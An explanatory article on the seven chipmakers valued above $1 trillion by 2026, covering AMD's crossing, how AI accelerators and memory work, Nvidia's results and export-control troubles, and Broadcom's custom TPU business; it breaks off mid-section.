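# The trillion-dollar chipmakers of 2026: Nvidia, Broadcom, SK hynix and AMD, and why Intel was not among them

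## Which chipmakers were worth more than $1 trillion in September 2026

Chipmakers supply the processors, memory and networking parts inside the data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2023 and 2026, seven of them passed $1 trillion in market value. The first six were Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron of the United States, TSMC of Taiwan, and Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a Californian processor designer, became the seventh on 21 September 2026. Intel, AMD's rival in processors for decades, was worth about $640 billion that day.

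### The day AMD crossed

AMD's shares were up 9.6% at a record $613.31 on Monday morning, according to *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Intel rose about 12%. Earlier that day in Seoul, Samsung had gained almost 5% after South Korea's customs service reported record chip exports of $34.12 billion for the first 20 days of September, more than three times the figure a year earlier (Park, 2026, *KOSPI regains 7,000 as Samsung Electronics shares surge on record chip exports*).

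Reuters cited no announcement by AMD that morning. Investors had lost enthusiasm for chipmakers over the summer because they doubted that the largest cloud companies could keep spending so heavily. Higher oil prices, which Reuters linked to the conflict between the United States and Iran, and the prospect of high interest rates had added to the pressure. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, told Reuters he thought money was moving back into AI shares because investors now saw AI as the only business likely to do well if the Federal Reserve slowed the economy. This is one fund manager's view, and explanations of daily price moves are hard to test.

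Reuters also gave two longer-term reasons for AMD's rise. AMD had started to compete with Nvidia in selling complete systems as well as single chips, and demand had grown for central processing units, the general processors that work alongside AI chips in servers, where AMD was taking customers from Intel. The day's prices fit the second reason fairly well. AMD and Intel, which both make server processors, each rose by about a tenth or more, while a broad index of chip shares rose 2.7%. Broadcom, which makes other kinds of chip, was up only 1.22% when TechSpot's *AMD just joined the $1 trillion club, beating Intel to the milestone* (2026) appeared. But Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, was up nearly 8.3% at that time, so demand for server processors is unlikely to have been the only cause.

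Ruberry (2026), in *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*, noted that the AI assistant of Meta, a major AMD customer, had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. In August, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had also forecast that the company's data-centre sales would double in 2027. Her forecast is unlikely to have triggered the jump on 21 September, because it was already a month old and AMD's revenue guidance in August had disappointed investors.

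### What a market value measures

Market capitalisation, or market value, is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. AMD reached $1 trillion at about $613 a share, which implies roughly 1.63 billion shares. Monday morning's rise of about $54 a share therefore added close to $90 billion to the company's value.

AMD's share price moved above and below the level needed for a $1 trillion valuation during the session. TechSpot recorded $607.24 at one point, or about $990 billion in market value. *AMD Joins NVIDIA In Elite $1 Trillion Club* (Lilly, 2026) reports a peak of $616.69 and a close of $615.52. At the close, the company was worth about $1.003 trillion. The share count of 1.63 billion used here is rounded, so the calculation alone can't confirm a margin of only $3 billion. The stronger evidence is that AMD closed above the price at which Reuters had already valued it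 at more than $1 trillion. A fall of about 0.3% from the close would have taken it back below that mark.

AMD's market value of more than $1 trillion is the number of its shares multiplied by $615.52, the price the last buyers of the day paid for some of them on 21 September. An owner who tried to sell a tenth of the company at once would almost certainly get less per share. Because the latest trades set the value of every share, market value can move a long way without any comparable change in the business. AMD's shares fell below $200 a few times before April 2026, which valued the company at less than $330 billion, and by September they were worth three times as much.

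### The seven companies

The companies are listed in the order they first passed $1 trillion. Samsung's and SK hynix's September values are calculated from their Seoul share prices.

| Company | First passed $1 trillion | Market value and its date | What it sells to AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2023 | $5.48 trillion, 21 September 2026 | AI processors and complete AI systems |
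| TSMC | 8 July 2024, briefly, in New York | Above $1 trillion, July 2025, at the Taipei close | Manufacturing of other companies' chips |
| Broadcom | 13 December 2024 | $1.73 trillion, 21 September 2026 | AI processors for single customers, networking chips |
| Samsung Electronics | 6 May 2026 | $1.1–1.2 trillion, 21 September 2026, common stock only | Memory chips, manufacturing of other companies' chips |
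| Micron | 26 May 2026 | $1.18 trillion, 21 September 2026 | Memory chips |
| SK hynix | 27 May 2026 | About $0.99 trillion, 21 September 2026, at the Seoul close | Memory chips |
| AMD | 21 September 2026 | About $1.00 trillion, 21 September 2026 | General processors and AI processors |

American news reports called AMD the fourth chipmaker to reach $1 trillion because they counted only US companies. A worldwide list also includes TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix. These three are harder to rank because their main shares trade in Taiwan dollars or Korean won, and two of them also have shares in New York that trade at a separate price.

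There are three defensible dates for when TSMC became a trillion-dollar company, partly because its value depends on whether the New York or Taipei share price is used. In New York it trades as American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that a US bank issues against shares in a foreign company. The ADRs rose by as much as 4.8% on 8 July 2024, taking TSMC to $1 trillion just after the opening bell, as Bloomberg's *TSMC Hits $1 Trillion in Market Value on Relentless AI Rally* (2024) reported. Shortly afterwards, TechSpot valued the company at only about $816 billion, based on its share price in Taipei. The ADRs took TSMC above $1 trillion again on 17 October 2024, when they jumped more than 12% on strong results, according to McKenna's *TSMC joins $1 trillion club as Q3 earnings spark chip sector rally* (2024). In Taipei the company did not close above $1 trillion until July 2025, as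 Bloomberg Law's *TSMC's Taiwan Stock Value Surpasses $1 Trillion Amid AI Frenzy* (2025) recorded.

Broadcom's market value closed above $1 trillion for the first time after the company reported its annual results and its shares rose 24% in a day, according to NBC New York's *Broadcom stock closes up 24%, pushing company past $1 trillion market cap*.

Then in May 2026 the three big makers of memory chips all passed $1 trillion within three weeks. Samsung's common stock reached 1,500 trillion won, or $1.03 trillion, on 6 May, according to Reuters' *Samsung Electronics joins $1 trillion club* (2026). Micron followed on 26 May, after UBS raised its share price target from $535 to $1,625, the highest of the 46 brokerages covering the company, according to Reuters' *Micron joins $1 trillion club as AI race powers memory chip boom* (2026). SK hynix passed $1 trillion in Seoul the next day. It was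 the third Asian company to do so, after TSMC and Samsung, according to Mealha's *Memory chip giants SK Hynix and Micron cross $1tn valuation* (2026).

By 21 September SK hynix had fallen to just under $1 trillion, at least at its Seoul share price. Its share count can be worked out from its New York listing in July. Yonhap's *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026) put the sale at 177.9 million ADRs, each worth a tenth of a Seoul share, which makes 17.79 million shares. That was about 2.5% of the shares then outstanding, according to Nam's *SK hynix finishes filing for US depositary share offering* (2026), so the total afterwards was about 730 million. At the closing price of 1.87 million won and the exchange rate of 1,381 won to the dollar that Park reported, the company was worth about 1,365 trillion won, or $988 billion. A share price just over 1% higher would have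 brought it to $1 trillion. In New York, where trading began hours after Seoul had closed, reaching that value required an ADR price of about $137.

SK hynix's value reached 2,080.4 trillion won on 22 June, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung to become South Korea's most valuable company* (2026). Its September value was about a third lower.

Samsung was more clearly above $1 trillion. At 274,000 won, or about $198, per common share, it needed 5.04 billion shares to reach that value, and it has somewhat under 6 billion. The won had also strengthened since May, so $1 trillion was equal to 1,381 trillion won, down from about 1,456 trillion on the day Samsung first crossed the threshold.

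### One request through an AI server

These companies make different parts of the same machines. To see what each part does, suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract.

The text travels over the internet to a server in a data centre. The server's central processing unit (CPU) is a general processor that runs its programs and feeds its AI chips. The CPU checks the request and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. It then groups the request with those of other users and sends the batch to an accelerator.

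An accelerator is a chip built to do the large matrix calculations of AI much faster than a general processor can. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which is programmable and which Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers. A custom accelerator, such as Google's TPU, is designed for one customer's workloads, although that customer may also rent it out, as Google does through its cloud business.

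An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large tables called matrices. To process a token, the accelerator turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Multiplying by a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. The result for each row doesn't depend on the results for the others, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on many rows at once. A CPU has far fewer units, but they are more versatile and suit ordinary programs, in which each step tends to depend on the one before.

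The accelerator also has to fetch the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 100 billion one-byte weights takes up 100 gigabytes. If it uses all its weights for every token, the accelerator must read all 100 gigabytes to produce each one. With memory that delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second, this takes a fiftieth of a second, so the user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens the read. Operators also group requests into batches so that one read of the weights can serve many users.

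Ordinary DRAM, a computer's working memory, is too slow to keep an accelerator supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the accelerator, which can then read data very quickly. An accelerator without enough HBM spends much of its time waiting for data, so customers who buy more accelerators must also buy more memory. This largely explains how three memory companies could pass $1 trillion in value after the processor designers did.

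The largest models do not fit into the memory of one accelerator, so operators split them across several, which have to exchange partial results for every token. Network chips and cables carry this traffic, and a slow connection leaves expensive accelerators idle. This is one reason to buy a rack-scale system, a cabinet of accelerators, CPUs and networking that a supplier sells as one machine.

At the end of each pass, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next pass, until the summary is complete. The CPU turns the tokens back into words and sends them to the user. If the assistant also has to search the web or run a program, CPUs do most of that extra work. So the demand for CPUs that Reuters described can grow together with the demand for accelerators, even though accelerators do nearly all the work of running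 the model.

### Training and inference

The contract summary is an example of inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The model's weights don't change during inference. The developer sets them earlier, during training, by finding values that work well.

In the main stage of training a language model, accelerators process an enormous body of text, predicting each token from those before it. A program measures how far the predictions were from the real text and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the better direction and continues with the next batch. A large training run repeats this cycle on thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. The machines must repeatedly combine their corrections, so training depends heavily on the network between them.

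The cost of a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it. Inference costs something with every answer, so the bill rises with the number of users and the length of the replies. A chip can also be good at one kind of work and less suitable for the other. Inference for a single, well-understood model is a narrower task than training new ones, so it is easier to do with a custom chip.

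### Who designs the chips and who makes them

Nvidia and AMD are fabless companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. TSMC is the largest foundry, and its customers include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Apple, Qualcomm and even Intel, which has its own factories. McKenna put TSMC's share of advanced chip manufacturing at roughly 90% in October 2024.

By contrast, SK hynix, Micron and Samsung both design their memory chips and make them in their own factories. Samsung also runs a foundry business. When demand rises, these companies have to pay for new plants themselves. SK hynix, for instance, planned to spend money from its New York listing on a production site in South Korea.

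An Nvidia or AMD accelerator thus contains the work of several of the seven companies. Nvidia or AMD designs it, TSMC makes the processor, and a memory company supplies the HBM beside it. Nvidia and AMD compete for the same buyers and for space in the same factories, and a shortage at TSMC or among the memory makers limits what either can sell.

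## Nvidia: GPUs and complete AI systems

Nvidia was worth more than five times as much as AMD on 21 September 2026. Jensen Huang and two other engineers founded it in 1993 to make graphics chips, and data centres now bring in more than 90% of its revenue. Nvidia sells data centres GPUs, the CUDA software for programming them, and the links that let a rack of GPUs work as one machine.

### How a GPU multiplies matrices

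A computer drawing one frame of a video game must calculate the colours of millions of pixels, and it can usually calculate each one without knowing the others. Graphics chips therefore came to have thousands of small arithmetic units that run the same instructions on different data. This design also suits the matrix multiplications used in AI.

Suppose two tokens reach an accelerator in one batch, and the model represents each by a list of only two numbers: (1, 2) for the first token and (3, 4) for the second. The weights form a matrix with two columns, (5, 7) and (6, 8). For each result, the chip multiplies a token's list by a column, number by number, and adds up the products:

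| | Column (5, 7) | Column (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Token (1, 2) | 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 | 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| Token (3, 4) | 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 | 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 |

This takes eight multiplications and four additions. None of the four results depends on another, so four arithmetic units could compute them at the same time. In general, multiplying *m* tokens, each a list of *k* numbers, by a matrix with *n* columns takes *m* × *k* × *n* multiplications and nearly as many additions. For 64 tokens and a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, that is 6.4 billion multiplications, which produce 640,000 independent results.

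The H100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU in 2023, has 16,896 general arithmetic units. It also has 528 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix in one step. These do most of the arithmetic in AI and can perform up to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, they could finish the 64-token product in about 13 microseconds.

Fetching the weights takes longer. At two bytes each, 100 million weights occupy 200 megabytes, which the H100's memory takes about 60 microseconds to deliver. The tensor cores would be idle for more than three-quarters of that time. Arithmetic and fetching take equally long only when the batch reaches about 300 tokens. Nvidia has therefore had to speed up memory as well as arithmetic in each new generation. Using numbers with fewer bits helps with both, since a 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one and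 needs a simpler multiplier, though it is less precise.

### CUDA

Scientists who wanted to use early GPUs for general calculations had to express those calculations as drawing instructions. Nvidia removed this requirement with CUDA, introduced in 2006. A programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, in a version of an ordinary programming language such as C++. The GPU then runs thousands of copies, called threads, each with its own number. In the two-token example, a kernel could start four threads. Each would use its number to find its token and column, do two multiplications and one addition, and store one result.

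That kernel would be slow on a large matrix because the threads would keep fetching the same weights from memory. A faster kernel copies a block of weights into a small memory on the chip, where many threads can reuse it, and fetches the next block while they work. The best block size differs between GPUs, so programmers have to retune the kernel for each generation.

Nvidia's engineers do much of this tuning and supply the results as libraries. One library multiplies matrices, another performs the standard operations of neural networks, and a third manages the traffic between GPUs. Most AI developers never write a kernel. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which began at Meta and calls Nvidia's libraries when it runs on an Nvidia GPU.

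### A rack that works as one machine

If an operator divides the 10,000 columns of a matrix among 72 GPUs, each handles about 139 of them and finishes much sooner. But each GPU then holds only part of the result, and the next layer of the model needs all of it, so the GPUs have to exchange their parts. A model with 100 layers may need a hundred or more of these exchanges for every token.

Nvidia's GPUs make these exchanges over NVLink. Switch chips in the rack connect every GPU to every other one, so a program can use the memory of all 72 almost as a single pool. Traffic between racks travels over slower networks, so operators try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data inside one rack.

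The current rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia said in its November 2026 results had shipped. CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius are among the cloud companies receiving it, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These are the specifications Nvidia gave when it presented the system in January 2026:

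| | One GPU | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1 Rubin GPU | 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs |
| High-bandwidth memory | 288 gigabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Speed of that memory | 22 terabytes a second | About 1,580 terabytes a second |
| NVLink speed | 3.6 terabytes a second | 260 terabytes a second |
| Peak 4-bit operations in inference | 50 quadrillion a second | 3.6 quintillion a second |

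A model with a trillion one-byte weights is far too large for one of these GPUs but takes up only about a twentieth of the rack's high-bandwidth memory. If all 72 GPUs read their shares of the weights at once, they would finish in about 0.6 milliseconds. That limits the answer to one user to roughly 1,600 tokens a second, and communication between the GPUs lowers that limit.

The power use and price of a Vera Rubin rack are less certain. The first rack of this kind, the GB200 NVL72, draws about 120 kilowatts, and industry analysts expected the new one to draw between 190 and 230. Nvidia publishes no list price. HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that a GB200 rack would sell for about $3 million, or $42,000 per GPU including the rest of the rack's hardware. A Vera Rubin rack probably costs more, because it contains more memory of a more expensive kind.

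Selling whole racks lets Nvidia earn money on the CPUs, switches and cables as well as the GPUs. It also means that a rival needs a good system as well as a good chip, and AMD has begun to supply one. Since 2025 Nvidia has also offered NVLink to companies that design their own chips, so a customer can buy another company's processor and still pay Nvidia for the connections. Nvidia announced one such collaboration, with the South Korean chip designer Rebellions and SK Telecom, on 8 November 2026.

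### Three years of results

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was the third of its fiscal 2027. The table compares it with the third quarters reported in Nvidia (2025) and in the company's 2023 release.

| Quarter ending in October | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $18.1 billion | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $14.5 billion | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion |
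| Data centres' share of revenue | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| Gross margin | 74.0% | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $20 billion | $65 billion | $130 billion |

Nvidia's revenue grew more than sixfold in three years, while its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, barely changed. The company sold far more without having to cut its prices relative to its costs. In the latest quarter, its operating profit was $77.5 billion after $9.2 billion of operating expenses, or 67% of revenue.

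The forecast of $130 billion, which Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) also reported, is 12% higher than revenue in the October quarter. But the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, as secwatch.observer noted, so revenue per week would rise only 4%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Total revenue grew 20% in the October quarter.

Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously. It predicted $54 billion for the October quarter of 2025 and took in $57 billion. If it beat the new forecast by the same proportion, revenue per week would rise by about 10%. Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028 to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That requires growth of about 15% a quarter, so the company must expect sales growth to speed up again after January.

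Nvidia expects gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the coming quarter. On $130 billion of sales, that would mean about $4 billion less gross profit than at the October quarter's margin. Higher memory prices and the early costs of a new rack are likely causes.

Nvidia has also increased its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. The direct cost of the products Nvidia sold in the October quarter was about $29 billion, so at that rate the commitments would last more than three years. They make sense if sales keep growing quickly, but if demand fell, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for parts or factory space it might not need.

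### Does CUDA keep customers from leaving?

Investors often cite CUDA as the reason customers stay with Nvidia even when another chip is cheaper. A company that switches has to replace kernels tuned for Nvidia's GPUs, check that its models still give the same answers and teach its engineers new tools. Several AI developers have tried switching, with mixed results.

Apple trained the language models it presented in 2024 on Google's TPUs, according to its technical paper. This is better evidence that an outside company can manage without CUDA than Google's own long use of TPUs, because Google wrote the software for them. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

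This variety has caused Anthropic trouble. In September 2025 the company explained three faults that had made Claude's answers worse for some users over several weeks. One came from a wrong setting on TPU servers, and another from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPU. Anthropic fixed both and still agreed later that autumn to use up to a million TPUs.

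DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had less success. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site to help, but never completed a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept trying to use Huawei's chips for inference. The problem was partly weak software, but Huawei's chips were also less stable than Nvidia's and had slower links. Inference looks easier to move than training, because it uses fewer kinds of operation and a fault in one machine doesn't spoil weeks of work on thousands of others.

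The size of the customer matters at least as much. If another chip cut accelerator costs by 20%, a company that spends $10 billion a year on accelerators would save $2 billion, enough to pay 2,000 engineers $1 million each to rewrite its software. A company that spends $10 million would save enough to pay two. The rewriting may be about equally hard for both, so the small company stays with Nvidia, while the large one could switch.

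Nvidia's sales fit this only in part. Its hyperscale customers, the group with the most money to switch, bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in the October quarter of 2026. That was about 70% more than a year earlier, based on growth rates from secwatch.observer, even though several of these customers also use custom accelerators. They seem to have added other chips without giving up Nvidia's. But when accelerators are scarce, a large buyer may take every one it can get, so its purchases are weak evidence of how much it values CUDA.

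Sales to smaller clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled over the same period, to $47.5 billion. CUDA probably matters more to these buyers. A cloud company needs chips that already run its users' programs, and most of those programs were written for Nvidia's chips. The sales figures are also an imperfect measure of preference, because Nvidia has invested in some of its customers.

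The better test will come when supply catches up with demand. If large customers can then credibly threaten to switch to rival chips, Nvidia should have to accept lower margins. So far Nvidia's software seems to have slowed customers down and limited how much work they move to rival chips, without stopping the richest ones. Nvidia is also buying further into the tools that developers use. In November it had an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public site for sharing AI models.

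### US export rules for China

US export controls can stop Chinese customers from buying Nvidia's GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and has tightened the rules in stages since October 2022. BIS's decisions on licence applications largely determine what a company can sell there.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse these export license applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved one class of chips to case-by-case review. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, to qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

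Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a GPU from 2024, does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Its memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it qualifies under both limits. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, scores around 36,000 and exceeds both limits, and the Rubin GPUs exceed them by much more.

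An H200 must also pass tests in an independent US laboratory before it leaves the country. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license to send the same chip to China from a third country, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

Chinese companies can also try to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad or rent time on machines in other countries. On 31 May BIS confirmed that sales to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China need a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that US officials disagreed over whether the earlier rules had allowed these sales without a licence.

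Renting came under control on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200s, or somewhat over 300 Blackwell GPUs. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
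- Advanced AI chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt.
- BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration had declined to enforce it since May 2025.

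The rule is already in force, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

### What the rules have cost Nvidia

The clearest loss came in April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. It also reported $2.5 billion of sales it could not make that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government reversed its decision three months after halting the sales.

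The opening for the H200 has brought Nvidia little revenue. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If so, slow licensing does not fully explain the low number. China's government has discouraged its companies from buying the chips Nvidia is permitted to sell them, which probably also reduced orders.

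Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. China, including Hong Kong, provided about 13% of the company's revenue in the year to January 2025. If China had kept that share and other customers had bought as much as they did, Nvidia would have sold about $17 billion more in the October quarter of 2026. This is an upper estimate of the lost sales. The true loss is likely to be much smaller as long as supply is short, because other customers buy the chips that Nvidia can't send to China, but it would grow if demand elsewhere weakened.

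The November rule could also end some of Nvidia's sales to data centres in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese companies. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips, over possible violations of the export rules.

### Huang's resignation and return

Megaspeed was also central to the events that briefly cost Huang his job. On 8 November 2026 Nvidia announced that independent directors would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board added that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, reported that Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman and Megaspeed executive suspected of being a spy, and that the Justice Department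 had not concluded whether she was one.

The directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to conduct the inquiry. Huang resigned as chief executive, president and director on 12 November. Nvidia appointed Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent one. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the first chair of its board.

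There were early signs that the affair might affect sales. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reported that Nvidia resellers had heard from a few uneasy customers and that at least one customer had held back a purchase. The results Kress presented five days later can't show how common this was, because the quarter had ended two weeks before the board announced its inquiry.

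Jones told analysts on the results call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour and that senior US officials had given them confidence that his return posed no national security risk. President Trump said his own intervention had been very important. The shares, which had fallen sharply that month, rose by about a third that day, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). Kress had led the company for 11 days and remained chief financial officer.

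The board's inquiry continues under its independent directors, who have also formed a committee to oversee export controls and national security. Nvidia is recruiting a chief compliance officer. Nolan cited a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC had opened a civil investigation into whether the company's disclosures misled investors.

Congress is pursuing the export question separately. House members interviewed Huang for 12 hours on 1 December and came away frustrated, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Two days later, members of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about smuggled chips and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). On 5 December the House committees released a summary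 of their interview. By their count, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026).

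## Broadcom: accelerators designed for one customer

Several of Nvidia's largest customers also order accelerators designed for their own use, and Broadcom is the biggest supplier of these custom chips. Based in Palo Alto, California, it was worth a little under a third as much as Nvidia on 21 September 2026. Broadcom turns a customer's design into a finished chip, makes the switch chips that connect accelerators into clusters, and owns the business-software company VMware. Its longest-running AI project is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which the two companies have developed together for about ten years.

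### What a custom accelerator gives up and gains

A GPU has to run many kinds of program, including some that nobody had thought of when Nvidia designed it. It therefore needs circuits to schedule thousands of threads and move data between them. If designers know which programs a chip will run, they can leave out much of this circuitry and use the space for arithmetic and memory.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Google started work on its first TPU in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. The chip was highly specialised. It did only inference, mostly on 8-bit numbers, and had about a dozen instructions, and its control circuits took up 2% of its area. On Google's own models it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Nvidia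 GPU or an Intel CPU of the same period. That GPU had no tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, so the advantage over a current GPU must be far smaller.

This efficiency makes the chips less flexible. In July 2016, two types of neural network made up about 90% of the TPU's work. Language models now largely use a newer type, the transformer, instead. The TPU's design remained useful because transformers also consist mainly of matrix multiplications, but a chip more specialized for the models of 2016 might have become useless within a few years. The customer also has to supply software to replace Nvidia's CUDA, and will find few buyers for chips it no longer wants.

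The option to buy custom chips can help a company pay less for GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to buy them. The figure comes from the firm's own cost model, and outsiders can't verify what OpenAI would have paid without the threat.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, went further on the September 2026 results call, saying that custom accelerators match or beat GPUs on their owners' models at less than half the cost, according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Tan was selling these chips and gave no prices. He cited OpenAI's comparison of its new chip, Jalapeño, with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, but Nvidia has since begun shipping the newer Vera Rubin.

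### How a TPU multiplies matrices

The main part of the first TPU is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 small cells that each multiply two numbers, add the result to a running sum and pass numbers to their neighbours. It is called systolic because all the cells work in step, in a rhythm like a heartbeat.

The multiplication from the Nvidia section shows how it works. The tokens are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the columns of weights are (5, 7) and (6, 8), and a grid of two by two cells is enough:

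1. The chip loads one weight into each cell. The top row holds 5 and 6, and the bottom row holds 7 and 8. The weights then stay where they are.
2. The tokens' first numbers, 1 and then 3, enter the top row from the left. They move one cell to the right at each step.
3. The tokens' second numbers, 2 and then 4, enter the bottom row one step later. Each arrives just as the matching running sum comes down from the cell above.
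4. Finished sums leave from the bottom row.

| Step | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | Idle |
| 3 | Idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | Idle | Idle | Idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The four results in bold are the same as the GPU's, but the chip reads each of a token's numbers from memory only once, and every cell in the row then uses it. In the full grid, each number read is used in 256 multiplications. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google chose this arrangement because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic. The grid ran at 700 million steps a second. Each of its 65,536 cells could perform two operations per step, for a total of about 92 trillion operations a second.

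The cells in the small example were idle half the time, but in a long batch the idle steps come only at the start and the end. The first TPU took 256 steps to load the next block of weights while it worked on the current one, so a batch of fewer than 256 tokens left the grid waiting for weights. Cells also go unused when a matrix doesn't fit the grid evenly. A matrix with 300 columns needs two passes through a grid 256 columns wide, and the second pass uses only 44 of the grid's columns. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) noted that a systolic array packs in arithmetic units more densely than a GPU but is hard to enlarge because it is square.

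Nvidia's tensor cores use a similar method on much smaller blocks. According to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), the main difference is that both matrices move through Nvidia's grid, while the TPU keeps one in place. So TPUs and GPUs have become more alike since 2015, and much of the remaining cost difference probably comes from who takes the profit on each chip.

### From a design to a delivered chip

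Contracts for custom chips are confidential, but the usual course of a project is well known in the industry. Google and Broadcom have also published some details of theirs.

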